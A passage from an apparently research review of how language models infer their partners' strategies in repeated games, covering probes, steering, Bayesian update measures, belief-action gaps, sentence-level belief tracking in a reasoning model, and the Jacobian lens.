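The same calculation gives 0.70 for the second type. The model must then estimate the partner's odds from the log and decide which of the two numbers is closer.

Accuracy could fall because the model fails to combine the steps or because the moves contain less evidence about the type. The examples suggest that weak evidence does not explain the first drop. In the one-step example, an A changes the odds between the types by a factor of 2.25. In the two-step example, an A in a red round changes them by a factor of more than 16, so a player who used the colours correctly should find the task easier. The three-step example is less clear. An A changes the odds by a factor of only 1.4 and a B by 1.65, so even a perfect reasoner would need more rounds to tell these types apart.

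Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in more than the number of steps. They also tested whether the hidden state still contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not read. The same decline appeared when they used a small neural network instead of the linear probe, and it also appeared in the models' stated beliefs, so the choice of probe is unlikely to have caused it.

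### The first and latest moves are easiest to decode

The order of a memoryless partner's moves should not affect an agent's belief about it, because three As and two Bs are the same evidence in any sequence. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether Llama's hidden state in round 15 represented all the earlier moves equally. They fitted a separate probe for each of the partner's past moves and counted how many passes through the training data each probe needed.

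The first and most recent moves reached nearly perfect accuracy after only about 20 training passes, while moves from the middle of the game took the most training. Psychologists see a similar pattern in people, who remember the beginning and end of a list best.

Sobotka and colleagues say an opponent might exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and defecting in between. They did not test such an opponent, however, and a move that is harder to decode may still influence the next choice just as much. If harder-to-decode moves do have less influence, the problem would be more serious with reciprocators than with memoryless partners, because the decisive evidence about a reciprocator may be its single reply to a defection in the middle of the game.

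### Whether beliefs change by the right amount

To compare the changes in a model's beliefs with those that Bayes' rule justifies, Sobotka and colleagues used the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC), which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, had introduced for a different purpose. For two types z and z′, the calculation uses two quantities:

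observed update = log [ b(z) / b(z′) ] after the move − log [ b(z) / b(z′) ] before it

expected update = log [ P(move | z) / P(move | z′) ]

Here b(z) is the probability that the model's belief gives to type z, and the expected update is the evidence term in Bayes' rule, as before. The BCC for a round is the correlation between the observed and expected updates in that round, taken over all games:

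BCC = correlation(observed updates, expected updates)

A BCC of 1 means the observed updates are exactly proportional to the expected ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because the BCC is a correlation, it does not measure whether the updates are the right size. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight line to the observed updates against the expected ones. A Bayesian's line has a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means the updates are too small.

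The following invented example shows how the two measures can differ. It gives two agents' updates, in bits, in the same round of four games. A positive number is evidence for the second type.

| Probability of A (first type, second type) | Partner's move | Expected update | Cautious agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.63 | A | +1.17 | +0.58 | +1.97 |
| 0.28, 0.63 | B | −0.96 | −0.48 | −0.96 |
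| 0.50, 0.80 | A | +0.68 | +0.34 | −0.32 |
| 0.50, 0.80 | B | −1.32 | −0.66 | −1.12 |
| **BCC** | | | **1.00** | **0.85** |
| **Slope** | | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The cautious agent always updates in the right direction, but only half as far as it should. The erratic agent's updates are the right size on average, but in one game it updates in the wrong direction. Updates that are too small can add up to a substantial error. If a partner of the kind in the first row played A, A, B, A, a Bayesian who started at 50% would be 85% sure of the second type, while the cautious agent would be 71% sure.

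In the early rounds, internal beliefs had a much higher BCC than stated beliefs. Both declined as the game went on, and by round 10 the BCC of internal beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. The slope for Llama's internal beliefs started at about 1 and later fell below 1. In later rounds, these beliefs increasingly underreacted to new moves but did not generally shift in the wrong direction.

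A Bayesian's updates would not shrink in this way. The BCC uses log-odds, and with a memoryless partner, the same move shifts a Bayesian's log-odds by as many bits in round 15 as in round 2. Each new move does change the probability of a type by less as the player becomes more certain.

Imran and colleagues had already found that language models updated too little in a setting without repeated play. They gave the models pieces of evidence, such as a remark about a person's taste in books, and measured how the odds between two candidate favourite authors changed. The slope was below 1 in every model they tested and between 0.30 and 0.48 in those with listed figures. The correlation was higher in larger models, reaching 0.74 in the best one listed. These models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. Their slopes are not directly comparable with those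 from the matrix games, where the types' true odds were available, because Imran and colleagues calculated the expected updates from each model's own probabilities.

### Changing the belief inside the model

An accurate belief about a partner helps the agent only if it affects the agent's move. Earlier language models had trouble acting on their beliefs. In the rock-paper-scissors tests in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), models noticed some of the cycles in an opponent's play but could not choose the moves to beat them.

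Sobotka and colleagues tested the connection between belief and action by *steering*, which means altering the model's hidden state while it is choosing. A probe's weights define a direction in which the probe's estimate of the partner's odds changes. Adding a multiple of those weights to the hidden state therefore pushes the internal belief towards, for example, a partner who usually plays A, without changing the prompt.

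To find out how the model would play if the belief were true, the researchers ran the same game with a history from a partner who really had the target odds, and recorded the model's probabilities of playing A and B. Steering brought the model's play closer to this target in around 70% of 300 games, compared with the 50% expected from a change with no systematic effect.

The internal belief, or something closely related to it, therefore has some effect on the move. But the effect is unreliable, and the 70% includes even the smallest shifts towards the target.

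### Playing the best response to the belief

Steering measures whether a belief influences the move, but it does not measure how many points the agent loses by using the belief badly. For this, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief. This is the action a with the highest value of

b(A) × u(a, A) + b(B) × u(a, B),

where b(A) is the believed probability that the partner plays A, and u(a, A) is the agent's payoff from playing a when the partner does so. With the payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 3 used earlier and a belief of 63%, A is worth 5.78 points and B is worth 4.11, so the agent should play A.

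In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best response to the model's decoded internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure counts gains of any size. The comparison uses the model's probabilities for both actions, so a model that gives 98% to the better action still earns slightly less than a player who always chooses it. The percentage therefore mostly shows how often the best response to that belief was the better action.

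Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, which is equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time if the same amount were at stake in every game. The best response to Llama's internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, bringing the total to about 97.5% of the possible improvement. The hidden state therefore contained almost enough information for perfect play, but the model did not use most of it. Best responses to the stated beliefs would also have earned more than the models did.

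Some of this loss comes from games in which a player can choose correctly by comparing the payoffs, without any belief about its partner. When payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is better against both of the partner's moves in half of all games. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, B has a higher payoff than A whatever the partner does.

One cause of the wrong moves is Llama's preference for the label A, which is unrelated to the partner or the payoffs. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probabilities were much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A and not the action listed first.

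Some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. The standard prompt warned them that players "may adapt their strategies", although these partners never did. A player who took the warning seriously might give up points in one round to influence the partner in the next, and the best-response calculation counts any such move as a mistake.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

If a model fails to use a belief because the belief is hidden in its internal calculations, putting it into words might help. Sobotka and colleagues decoded each internal belief and wrote it into the prompt, so that the model could read an estimate of the partner's odds before choosing. The text strongly affected the models' moves but did not consistently raise their payoffs. It reduced their preference for the letter A, and they became more likely to choose B when B was the best response.

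The information was almost the same in both cases, since the text came from the model's own hidden state. The model still had to multiply the odds by the payoffs and compare the two results without writing anything down, and a more accurate belief cannot correct a mistake in that calculation.

More information about the partner's possible types did not reliably improve play either. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues added payoffs to all three type-identification tasks and counted how often the models chose the best response to the partner's true type. The rate fell between the one-step and two-step tasks, as belief accuracy had. In the three-step task, where the type was hardest to decode, the rate rose to 0.94 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen3. They suggest that the models responded directly to the moves and payoffs in that task, without identifying a type.

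The payoffs in the three-step example suggest a simpler explanation. When a partner plays its equilibrium mixture, the agent's two actions earn the same on average. In that example, A and B both earn an average of 6.37 points against the first type and 6.14 against the second. Either action would be a best response, so a high rate of best responses in such games would be weak evidence of good play.

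### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe might find information that the model never uses. The hidden state contains many traces of the prompt, and the probe, a formula fitted to thousands of correct answers, may pick out one that plays no part in choosing the move. Steering would then have little effect, for the uninteresting reason that it would leave the numbers that affect the move mostly unchanged.

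Sobotka and colleagues accept that this may be happening, but they argue that it would explain the belief-action gap rather than remove it. They define an internal belief as the best estimate a linear probe can extract at the moment of choice, whether or not the model uses it. They add that each later part of the model, like the probe, begins by multiplying the hidden state by a set of weights, so anything the probe can extract is easily available to the rest of the model. Finally, the payoff comparison involves no steering, and it gives the same result for the beliefs the model states in words.

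They also found that in Llama, the partner's type suddenly becomes easier to decode at around layer 30, and the model's next move becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. The type can still be decoded in those later layers. This order is expected if the model's belief about its partner contributes to its move, but it does not prove that it does.

The reply is right that the models wasted information, since they had what they needed to earn more points but did not earn them. It is less convincing as a claim about belief in the ordinary sense, because people usually act on what they believe. The experiments do not show that a model formed a view of its partner and then acted against it.

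Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found an even sharper contrast between information that researchers can decode and information that controls a move. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and open a door in a maze. When they pushed its hidden state in a direction associated with a particular move, the agent made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a push in a random direction. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning had far more effect. When they wrote that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure.

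Okcu and colleagues also measured the belief-action gap before and after the agent reasoned in writing. Using values inferred from the agent's own choices, they calculated how much worse its move was than the best move given its decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. Written reasoning can therefore bring moves closer to beliefs without improving the beliefs.

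Researchers can avoid the problem with probes by comparing a model's moves with the beliefs it states. Kingston and colleagues asked their models for a belief about the opponent in a separate prompt after each move, then checked whether the move was a best response to that belief. A random move would have been a best response about 37% of the time. In games where the models' moves varied with the situation, Qwen2.5 chose best responses 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral-Nemo 17 points more often, while OLMo-2 did so 4 points less often. But the belief prompt described an opponent that nobody could exploit, and the move prompt didn't describe the opponent at all. This difference in wording may explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and moves.

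### Reasoning models and newer models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with GPT-5 (released in August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026). The developers of these models do not give access to the hidden states, so the researchers could study only stated beliefs and moves. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before they answered, but GPT-5.4 mini, like the three open-weight models, had to answer immediately.

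Written reasoning made a clear difference in the type-identification tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, like the open-weight models, became less accurate as the number of steps increased, but the two reasoning models did better with two steps than with one. Blue and red rounds give a player two chances to find odds that separate the types, and the reasoning models benefited from the additional evidence. This supports the view that the open-weight models failed to combine the steps, rather than simply lacking evidence.

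The decline over time was harder to eliminate. The BCC and slope of all three models' stated beliefs fell as the game went on, though more slowly in the two reasoning models. The reasoning models also lost most of the preference for a particular letter. GPT-5.4 mini still had a preference, but for B.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to compare payoffs. In games with two actions, the best response to its stated belief would have earned more than its own play in only 8.5% of games. When they added a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%. This small increase in complexity brought back part of the belief-action gap. The models differ in size and training as well as in whether they reason in writing, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning alone.

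### What memoryless partners leave out

None of the partners in these matrix games responded to the agent, so a player has to count a partner's moves to form a correct belief about it, separately for each colour in the two-step task. Recognising tit-for-tat requires comparing each of the partner's moves with the player's own previous move. Sobotka and colleagues' study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether language models can identify reciprocators.

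The two-step task comes closest to testing agents against reciprocators, because replacing the colour of a round with the agent's previous move would turn the types into conditional strategies like those of Press and Dyson. Tit-for-tat, for example, would play C with probability 1 after the agent played C and 0 after it played D. The open-weight models' low accuracy with colours suggests that they might also struggle with reciprocators. However, the two-step prompt labels the colour of every round and gives each type's odds for it, while an agent facing an unknown reciprocator has to discover that its own moves matter.

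Acting consistently on the kind of belief in this study could even harm an agent that plays a reciprocator. Suppose a partner has cooperated in four of five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The partner could be memoryless and cooperate 80% of the time, or it could be playing tit-for-tat and have responded to a single defection by the agent. An agent that believes only that its partner cooperates 80% of the time will defect, by the same reasoning as Qwen3-8B in Jung and colleagues' experiment, even if the partner is playing tit-for-tat and the game is likely to continue. The agent would have no belief-action gap by the measure above, but it would still lose points because its belief leaves out how the partner responds.

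Because the histories were random, the models did not choose the earlier moves in the log, so the experiments also cannot show whether a model would make a move to learn about its partner. A model would have no reason to do this with a memoryless partner, because no move would reveal more than any other. Das and Dube, by contrast, used reciprocators, and found that their model's beliefs and moves were related in most games when it reasoned in writing.

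## How a reasoning model identifies its partner within one round

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025 with 14 billion parameters, inferred its partner's strategy. The model reasoned in writing before each move, and the researchers measured how its view of the partner changed from one sentence to the next. It played 250 games, 50 against each of ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and RANDOM. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt did not state the length, and the log showed only the last ten rounds.

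### Reading the belief after every sentence

To find the model's belief at a given point, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the reasoning off after that sentence, added the marker that normally ends it, and asked a multiple-choice question about the opponent's type. They did not let the model write an answer. Instead they took the score z that it gave to each of the five option letters and converted the scores into probabilities:

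P(TFT) = exp(z_TFT) / [exp(z_ALLC) + exp(z_ALLD) + exp(z_TFT) + exp(z_GRIM) + exp(z_RANDOM)]

A separate two-option question gave the probabilities of cooperating and defecting. Asking both questions after every sentence produced one curve for the belief and one for the move. The belief is stated in response to a question, but the probabilities show changes that a one-word answer would hide.

The question also lists five types, which the game prompt does not. The method therefore tests whether the model can pick its partner's rule from a list, which is easier than coming up with the rule unaided. The five probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot assign any probability to a type outside the list, such as a partner who forgives occasionally.

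In round 14 of a game against ALLC, for example, the model restated the prompt for ten sentences without forming a clear belief about its opponent. In the eleventh, it observed that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and P(ALLC) rose above chance. Over several sentences beginning with "Wait", it then reread the log and corrected "almost all" to "all". The belief settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high until the end.

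### What reasoning changed

The table compares the model's answers before it had written any reasoning with its answers after the complete text, averaged over all rounds.

| Partner | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.017 | 0.878 | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| TFT | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.352 |
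| GRIM | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| RANDOM | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| ALLD | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.342 | 0.936 |

Reasoning helped most against ALLC, which the model almost never identified at first. Its first guesses were never right for RANDOM but were right nine times in ten for ALLD. A preference for certain option letters, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found in Llama, could partly explain this difference.

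TFT is the only partner against which the model's moves got worse. The best move against TFT is cooperation, while against ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM it is defection (whether an agent ought to exploit an unconditional cooperator is a separate question). Converting the figures into probabilities of defection shows what happened:

| Partner | Probability of defecting, before | Probability of defecting, after |
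|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| ALLD | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| RANDOM | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| TFT | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation by about the same amount with all four partners, so recognising a reciprocator contributed little to its good initial score against TFT. Reasoning made it lean towards defection with all four, though the shift was smallest against TFT. This suggests that the model took some account of its partner's type, but not enough to keep cooperating.

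The high final score against GRIM overstates how well the model played. Its average probability of defecting was already 0.63 in the first ten rounds, so it must have triggered GRIM's punishment early in most games. Defection is the best reply once that happens, so the model scored well for defecting in the rounds that followed. Over 30 rounds, steady cooperation with GRIM would have earned 90 points, compared with 34 for defecting from the start.

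Against RANDOM, the model played well without confidently identifying its partner's type. Its average belief in the correct type rose from 0.08 in the first ten rounds to only 0.39 in the last ten, but its probability of defecting rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Defection earns an average of 3 points a round against RANDOM and cooperation earns 1.5, so mistaking RANDOM for ALLC or ALLD does not lower the model's score. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that correct identification matters most when the best response is to cooperate, because the model tends to defect when it is unsure.

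### Which sentences affect the rest

If a sentence contributes to the model's inference, removing it should change what the model expects to write later. Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, left the others as they were, and compared the model's probabilities for each following word with and without it. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) × log [ P(w) / Q(w) ]

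Here P(w) is the probability of word w given the full text, and Q(w) is its probability after the removal. If the full text makes "always" 90% likely and "mostly" 10% likely, and the removal changes both to 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the removal instead changes them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is only 0.05 bits.

Neighbouring sentences usually affect each other more than distant ones, so the researchers divided each result by the average for pairs of sentences the same distance apart. They counted a later sentence as dependent on an earlier one if the result was at least eight times that average.

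Most of the model's reasoning consisted of reviewing the log, proposing and checking a type, and calculating expected payoffs. Against ALLC and ALLD, the model devoted about 31% of its reasoning to identifying the partner's strategy. Against the more ambiguous partners, that share fell by half, and backtracking and reciting the log took up about 46% of the text by the middle of the game and 50% near the end. The payoff calculation came late, after a long and often inconclusive review of past rounds.

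However, backtracking can matter a great deal. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the same 14-billion-parameter model outside games and estimated each sentence's importance by having the model rewrite its reasoning from that point. Sentences in which the model planned or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than those in which it calculated or recalled facts.

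Removing a sentence while keeping the later text fixed is a more limited test than rewriting. It shows whether the model's predictions draw on that sentence, but not how the round would have ended without it, because the model might have made the same point again a few lines later. For this reason, Macar (2025) argues in *Thought Branches* for resampling the later text many times, and reports that hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling in decision-making tasks.

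### Belief usually comes before the decision

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether changes in belief help to predict later changes in the move. This is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, and in its simplest form it fits an equation such as

change in move now = a × previous change in move + β × previous change in belief + error.

They also fitted the reverse equation, which predicts the belief from the move. The coefficient from belief to move was larger than the one from move to belief for every partner and at every time lag they tried.

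| Partner | Excess of belief-to-move coefficient over its reverse | Point in the text where the belief settles (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.168 | 40% |
| ALLD | 0.126 | 29% |
| TFT | 0.084 | 88% |
| RANDOM | 0.049 | 67% |
| GRIM | 0.032 | 82% |

The model's choice of move settled late, at a median of 98% of the way through its reasoning text. When the partner was easy to recognise, the model formed its belief early and then worked out what to do. With other partners, its belief was still changing near the end of the text.

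A Granger test can show that one change precedes another, but not that it causes the other. The model usually discusses the opponent before it calculates payoffs, so the belief would change first even if it had no effect on the payoff calculation. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B calculated that it should defect whatever its estimate of the partner, and such a calculation could produce the same order. Tirapongprasert and colleagues themselves describe beliefs as guiding the decision without being its only cause.

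### How tit-for-tat comes to look like a constant defector

The model became worse at identifying TFT as the game went on. Its average belief in the correct type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.48 in the next ten and 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Against ALLC, its average belief in the correct type rose from 0.65 to 1.0 over the same period.

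The model's own moves caused much of this decline. When it defects, TFT defects in reply, and the model responds by defecting again. As this cycle repeats, the cooperative moves gradually drop out of the ten-round log. The next table shows what remains if the model cooperates twice and then defects from round 3 onwards.

| Model is about to choose in | Rounds in the log | Moves shown for TFT | Moves ALLD would have made |
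|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1 to 3 | C C C | D D D |
| Round 8 | 1 to 7 | C C C D D D D | D D D D D D D |
| Round 13 | 3 to 12 | C, then nine D | ten D |
| Round 14 | 4 to 13 | ten D | ten D |

From round 14 on, the log is the same as it would be against ALLD or a triggered GRIM. A perfect reasoner who started with equal odds would assign a probability of almost exactly one third to each of the three types. If the model answers "ALLD" to such a log, it will be right in every game against ALLD and wrong in every game against TFT or GRIM. Answering "ALLD" to these logs therefore partly explains both its 96% accuracy with ALLD and its failures with the two reciprocators.

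Once the model believes its partner is ALLD, it keeps defecting, because defection is the best response to ALLD and further mutual defection adds no evidence against that belief. The model in this example would finish with 38 points, compared with 90 for steady cooperation. Cooperating as a test could break this loop, and the average probability of 0.43 for TFT would be high enough to justify it. But that average combines games in which the model gave TFT a fairly high probability with games in which it gave TFT a probability near zero, and in the latter a test would seem pointless.

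With a longer log, the model could avoid these errors, but the loop would still start. The model was already more likely than not to defect against TFT in the first ten rounds, when the log still contained every earlier move. A scripted partner also never cooperates first to end the loop, as a person or another language model might.

### Correct answers that the model gave up

In 94.6% of the TFT rounds that ended with the wrong type, the model had reached the correct answer earlier in its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues illustrate this with round 10 of one game. P(TFT) twice jumped to nearly 1 and fell back, then returned to 1 around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67. The model then returned to one of its own earlier defections ("But in Round 3, I Defected again"), and by sentence 75 P(TFT) had dropped to about zero and the probability of defecting was rising. The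 ten-round limit cannot explain this error, because the log still contained all nine earlier rounds, including the first, in which TFT always cooperates.

The 94.6% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a belief that swings this widely over dozens of sentences is likely to pass through the correct answer at some point, even if the model has no good reason for it. The share of correct answers against TFT also rose slightly over the reasoning, from 0.493 to 0.514, so the model must have corrected a wrong initial answer about as often as it abandoned a right one. On average, reasoning worsened the model's choice of move but not its identification of the partner's type.

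*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers a way to describe such losses. It takes the probability that a model would answer correctly if it stopped at a given step, and splits the change from one step to the next into an expected part, called drift, and a surprise that averages zero. Further reasoning should help when drift is positive and do harm when it is negative. For the choice of move, the drift over a whole round averaged about +0.56 against ALLC and −0.36 against TFT. Stopping early would therefore have improved the model's moves against TFT but made them much worse against ALLC, so the model would need to know its partner's strategy to decide whether to stop.

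Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute many of the bad moves to *premature commitment*, in which the model settles on a wrong type and does not reconsider. Studies of other tasks have found similar behaviour. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that when a model answered a multiple-choice question about an image wrongly, it typically already favoured the wrong option a quarter of the way through its reasoning and continued to favour it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found that models openly committed to a wrong hypothesis in only 7.5% of the reasoning texts it examined, but later revised it in just 20% of those.

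*Hypothesis lock-in* is one possible mechanism, but it fits the games poorly. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models it in three steps: the model draws a first hypothesis, writes reasoning that is likely to agree with it, and then states its confidence based on that reasoning. Longer reasoning would then raise confidence without correcting the first guess. In the games, however, the model abandoned nearly all its first guesses about ALLC, and its belief about TFT typically kept changing until 88% of the way through its reasoning.

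The evidence for premature commitment within a single round is therefore weaker than the term suggests. Tirapongprasert and colleagues define the settling point as the point after which the belief stays at its final value, so by definition the model does not reconsider after it. Against TFT, the model usually had only about an eighth of the text left in which to reconsider.

The wrong belief persists across rounds even though the model starts its inference afresh from the log each time. A wrong belief can affect the next round only through the move it led to. The model keeps reaching the same belief because the log contains a history of mutual defection, which would mislead any player who took it at face value.

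The model sounded more certain in later rounds, expressing confusion less often whether or not its belief was correct. This was reasonable against ALLC, because more evidence had accumulated, but not against TFT in a run of mutual defection, because the visible evidence had shrunk.

### What the hidden layers contain

A model may also draw on ideas that it never writes down. To look for these, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the *Jacobian lens*, a method for finding the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labelled answers.

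The method starts from the fact that a small change in the hidden state at one layer changes the hidden states at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. To read a particular hidden state, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

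lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's own table for converting a final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts picks out what a hidden state generally leads the model to say, not just what it does in one sentence.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the lens's top 20 words at each position in the reasoning and grouped the most frequent into seven families. For each family, they calculated the share of rounds in which at least one of its words appeared in the lens output but the model wrote none of them.

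| Family | Examples | Found by the lens but never written |
|---|---|---|
| Self as victim | vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| Risk | betray, gamble, risky | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, tit, mutual, forgive | 2.4% |

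In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model first wrote "exploit". The model had briefly considered whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat, but then turned to the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and defected. Later in the same text, while the model wondered whether it was stuck in a cycle of mutual defection, the lens showed "exploited" and a Chinese word for aversion.

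Two of the word families, punishment and exploitation, varied in frequency with the partner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each round's reasoning into 40 equal parts and counted how many contained words from each family. Punishment words appeared in 74.2% of the parts against RANDOM, 70.4% against TFT and 68.4% against GRIM, compared with 59.4% against ALLC and 55.8% against ALLD. Exploitation words were most common against RANDOM (25.4%) and ALLC (22.7%), and least common against ALLD (13.9%).

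These differences are too large to be chance, but they do not show that the model identified its partner correctly. RANDOM never punishes anyone, yet it prompted the most punishment words. The exploitation figures are also ambiguous. Tirapongprasert and colleagues list fear of exploitation among the things the model leaves unwritten, but that fear should be strongest against ALLD, which exploits every cooperative move. The model may instead be considering whether to exploit its partner, which would explain the pattern at least as well. The lens cannot distinguish between these explanations because it lists words without showing who does what to whom, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

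The percentages of unwritten words probably overstate how much the model leaves out. A long text contains thousands of positions with 20 candidate words each, so a word family has many chances to appear in the lens. The model can also express an idea in words outside the list, for example by writing that the opponent is taking advantage of it.

The lens may also be less reliable at this scale. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether smaller ones behave the same way. They found the lens noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and one of the three layers that Tirapongprasert and colleagues display, layer 8 of 48, falls in that range. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind,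 reports a partial replication on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. Some tests worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model was weaker. He considers the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects many false positives. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing the exploitation or punishment concepts changes how the model plays, but they propose this as a next step.

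### Whether the written reasoning is a reliable record

In these games, the written reasoning is fairly reliable evidence of which types the model considered and where it changed its mind. It is less reliable evidence of why the model defected, and the model's confident tone is only weak evidence that its belief is correct.

The reasoning text clearly affected the outcome. Without it, the model recognised ALLC in under 2% of rounds. When the model did reason, its move usually remained undecided until almost the last sentence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern for mathematics, logic and science questions. That study also cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer, using three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters. A single sentence, on average near the middle of the text, usually took the model from uncertainty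 to its final answer. Later sentences had almost no influence, even where the model seemed to be checking itself.

Part of the contrast comes from the measurements. Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest jump in confidence, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for the last departure from the final value, which tends to come later. Scalena and colleagues also kept only texts in which reasoning substantially improved the answer, which would exclude cases like the worsening play against TFT. The game may account for the rest, since a player who has identified its partner still has to work out how to respond.

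The reciprocity figures suggest that the model's written reasoning covers its inference about the partner most completely. When the lens found reciprocity words such as "mirror" or "tit", the model almost always wrote a word from the same list somewhere in the round, but the list includes "mutual", which is hard to avoid when discussing mutual defection. The words the model left out mostly concerned possible motives, such as fear of being a "sucker".

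Evidence from other tasks gives reason for caution about timing, even with this model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when the correct answer became likely in a model's hidden states with when it appeared in the text. Across nine models, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B the average was 55.7%, ranging from 24.5% on a test of professional knowledge to 89.6% on a task that involved tracking objects as people swapped them. Following a log of moves is more like tracking swapped objects, so the text may be a better record of partner inference than the average implies. The belief curves from the repeated games cannot confirm this, because they come from the model's answers to questions about its text, not from a separate reading of its hidden states.

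## Telling type inference apart from a fixed rule

An agent that copies its partner's last move treats different partners differently without forming any belief about them. If it plays tit-for-tat (TFT) for 30 rounds, it cooperates 30 times with an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) but only once with a constant defector (ALLD). An observer who saw only these totals might conclude that the agent had identified both partners, although each of its choices depended on at most the partner's previous move.

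This mirroring objection applies to every experiment that takes an agent's different behavior toward different partners as evidence of inference. It is most serious where researchers recorded only moves, because they then have no other evidence of what the agent believed about its partner.

### Two measures of reciprocity

Jung and colleagues designed SODE, short for Social Dynamics Evaluation, because two agents can earn the same average score with very different strategies. One part of it tests how an agent adapts to a partner it plays repeatedly, and the others cover reputation and groups. The adaptation test uses two measures:

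regime discrimination = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners

conditional cooperation drop = P(agent cooperates | both cooperated last round) − P(agent cooperates | only the agent cooperated last round)

If ALLC represents the generous partners and ALLD the extortionate ones, TFT has a regime discrimination of 30/30 − 1/30 = 0.97. Its conditional cooperation drop is 1, because it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after being exploited. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

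The partners in SODE are the four probabilistic strategies that Hilbe and colleagues used with students, and TFT does almost as well against them. The generous strategies start by cooperating and continue as long as the agent does, so TFT cooperates with them in all 30 rounds. The extortionate strategies start by defecting. TFT and the extortioner then take turns cooperating until the extortioner responds to a cooperative move by defecting, after which both defect for the rest of the game. On average, TFT cooperates in 2.2 rounds against strong extortion and 4.5 against mild extortion, which gives a regime discrimination of 0.89.

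The same calculation for other rules gives these scores:

| Agent's rule | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Grim trigger | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best response to each partner | 0 | about 0 |

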